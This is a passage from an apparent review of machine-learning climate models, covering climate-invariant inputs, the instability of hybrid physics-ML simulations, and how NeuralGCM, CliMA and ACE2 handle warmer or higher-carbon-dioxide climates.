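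### Humidity in a warmer climate

Global warming shifts the range of conditions a model has to handle. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so 4 °C of warming raises the maximum by about 31% (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). Suppose air in the training climate can hold at most 20 grams of vapour per kilogram. After 4 °C of warming, the limit is about 26 grams, and air at 90% of that limit holds 23.6 grams, more than any value in the training data. Its relative humidity, the amount of vapour divided by the maximum, is still 0.9, which is well inside the training range.

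Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, used this idea to help networks replace parameterisations. The networks receive a column of air and predict how clouds, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten it. Detailed simulations of clouds supplied the correct answers. The researchers transformed three inputs:

- Humidity became relative humidity.
- Temperature became buoyancy, a measure of how strongly air rising from the surface would float at each height.
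- The heat carried upwards by evaporation became a quantity adjusted for how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

These inputs resemble the rotation-invariant inputs of the turbulence model, but their invariance is only approximate. Their distribution stays nearly the same when conditions change, although individual values can vary.

The networks in the table trained on a simulated planet covered by ocean, with the sea 4 °C colder than today. The warm test raised sea temperatures by 8 °C, and the last test added continents but no warming. The figures are mean squared errors in W²/m⁴. Regularisation here means dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

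| Model | Training climate | 8 °C warmer | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| The same, with regularisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The transformed inputs made no difference in the training climate but cut the error in the warm one by 81%. A network trained directly in the warm climate had an error of 362, so most of the remaining error comes from the warm climate being harder to predict. Most of the improvement came from relative humidity, which on its own reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10. Beucler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a similar network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly but still made errors in a warmer climate. Those laws restrict only the network's outputs, so its inputs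 can still leave the training range.

The transformations were not enough when the planet had continents. On the cold planet, the network with transformed inputs still did worse than linear regression until the researchers added regularisation. When they trained on a warm ocean planet and tested on a warm planet with continents, the transformations lowered the error only from 1,354 to 1,241, while linear regression had an error of 507. They had chosen the transformations to offset changes in temperature, but the one for evaporation works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same rule.

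### Accurate networks in unstable simulations

These tests were offline, meaning that the network received correct inputs every time. In a hybrid model, the network's outputs change the simulated atmosphere, which then provides its next inputs. Suppose a small temperature disturbance should shrink by 2% per half-hour step, but the network makes it grow by 2%. After one step, the error is only 4% of the original disturbance. After 100 steps, or about two days, the true disturbance has shrunk to 13% of its original size, while the simulated one has grown sevenfold.

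Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, measured how often this goes wrong. They trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs and coupled them to a climate model whose seas were 4 °C warmer than in training. The share of simulations that ran for a full year without crashing was

- 4.5% with raw humidity
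- 13% with relative humidity
- 14% with relative humidity and the heating and moistening of the previous step
- 23% with relative humidity, north–south wind, ozone and the angle of the sun.

Using relative humidity tripled the chance that a simulation would finish, but most still crashed. The networks whose simulations finished most often had a higher offline error in the warm climate than those with relative humidity alone, so offline accuracy predicts stability poorly. Among simulations that finished in both climates, excluding those with raw-humidity networks, a small error in the original climate only weakly predicted a small error in the warm one.

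Lin and colleagues conclude that models with such design choices still need to be trained on several climates. They used simple networks and transformed only one of the three inputs that Beucler and colleagues transformed, so their crash rates don't apply to newer hybrids.

### NeuralGCM and later hybrids

Kochkov and colleagues at Google trained the network in NeuralGCM (2024) as part of the simulation, whereas Lin and colleagues trained theirs separately and coupled them afterwards. NeuralGCM's fixed part is a dynamical core, the code that solves the equations for large-scale motion. The network supplies the effects of clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale turbulence. As in the hybrid river models, training passes the forecast error back through the equations, so the network is adjusted according to how its outputs affect the forecast.

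Given observed sea temperatures, NeuralGCM accurately tracked measures of the climate over several simulated decades. But its developers reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations of motion hold in any climate, but the learned part must also represent clouds and radiation in conditions absent from its training data. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues describe how such models were later trained directly on satellite measurements of rain, whose daily cycle conventional climate models still simulate poorly.

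The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) builds more physical structure into its hybrid model, which calculates radiation from known physics and conserves air, water and energy. Learned components represent smaller-scale processes, such as the exchange of air between clouds and their surroundings. The team adjusts these components with the same ensemble Kalman approach used for some turbulence closures, until the simulated climate matches observed averages such as cloud cover.

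Calculating radiation separately matters because carbon dioxide and temperature have risen together in the historical record. When two inputs always rise together, the data determine only their combined effect, and a network can split that effect between them in any way. CliMA's developers did let a network learn how snow behaves, because today's range of latitudes and altitudes probably includes the snow conditions of a warmer world. These are reasonable arguments for where to use physics and where to use learning, but the review, which several of the developers co-wrote, reports no test of the full model in a much warmer climate.

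### Separating carbon dioxide from ocean warming

Researchers have also tested learned models without a physical core on conditions outside the record. In a recent comparison of AI climate models given historical sea temperatures, several reproduced the main features of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. Some underestimated the warming trend, and their predictions diverged in tests with uniformly warmer seas.

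ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a model can fail in this way despite hard constraints. It replaces the whole atmospheric model with a network whose architecture conserves the mass of dry air and balances the moisture budget. One version was trained on simulations in which the ocean had fully adjusted to present-day, doubled or quadrupled carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the climate at three times today's carbon dioxide, a level between two of those it was trained on.

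When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, however, the simulated atmosphere took only about 90 days to reach the climate corresponding to that level. The ocean should have delayed this for much longer, and the jump violated conservation of energy, which the architecture didn't enforce. In training, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean. Another version, trained on the historical period, predicted too little warming when carbon dioxide was held at its 1979 level and the sea warmed as observed.

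The developers fixed much of this by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently. The new version handled both cases better with about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier version. The added simulations came from a physical climate model, so better results mean closer agreement with that model. Physical models differ in how much warming they predict, and nobody can yet check those predictions against the future climate.
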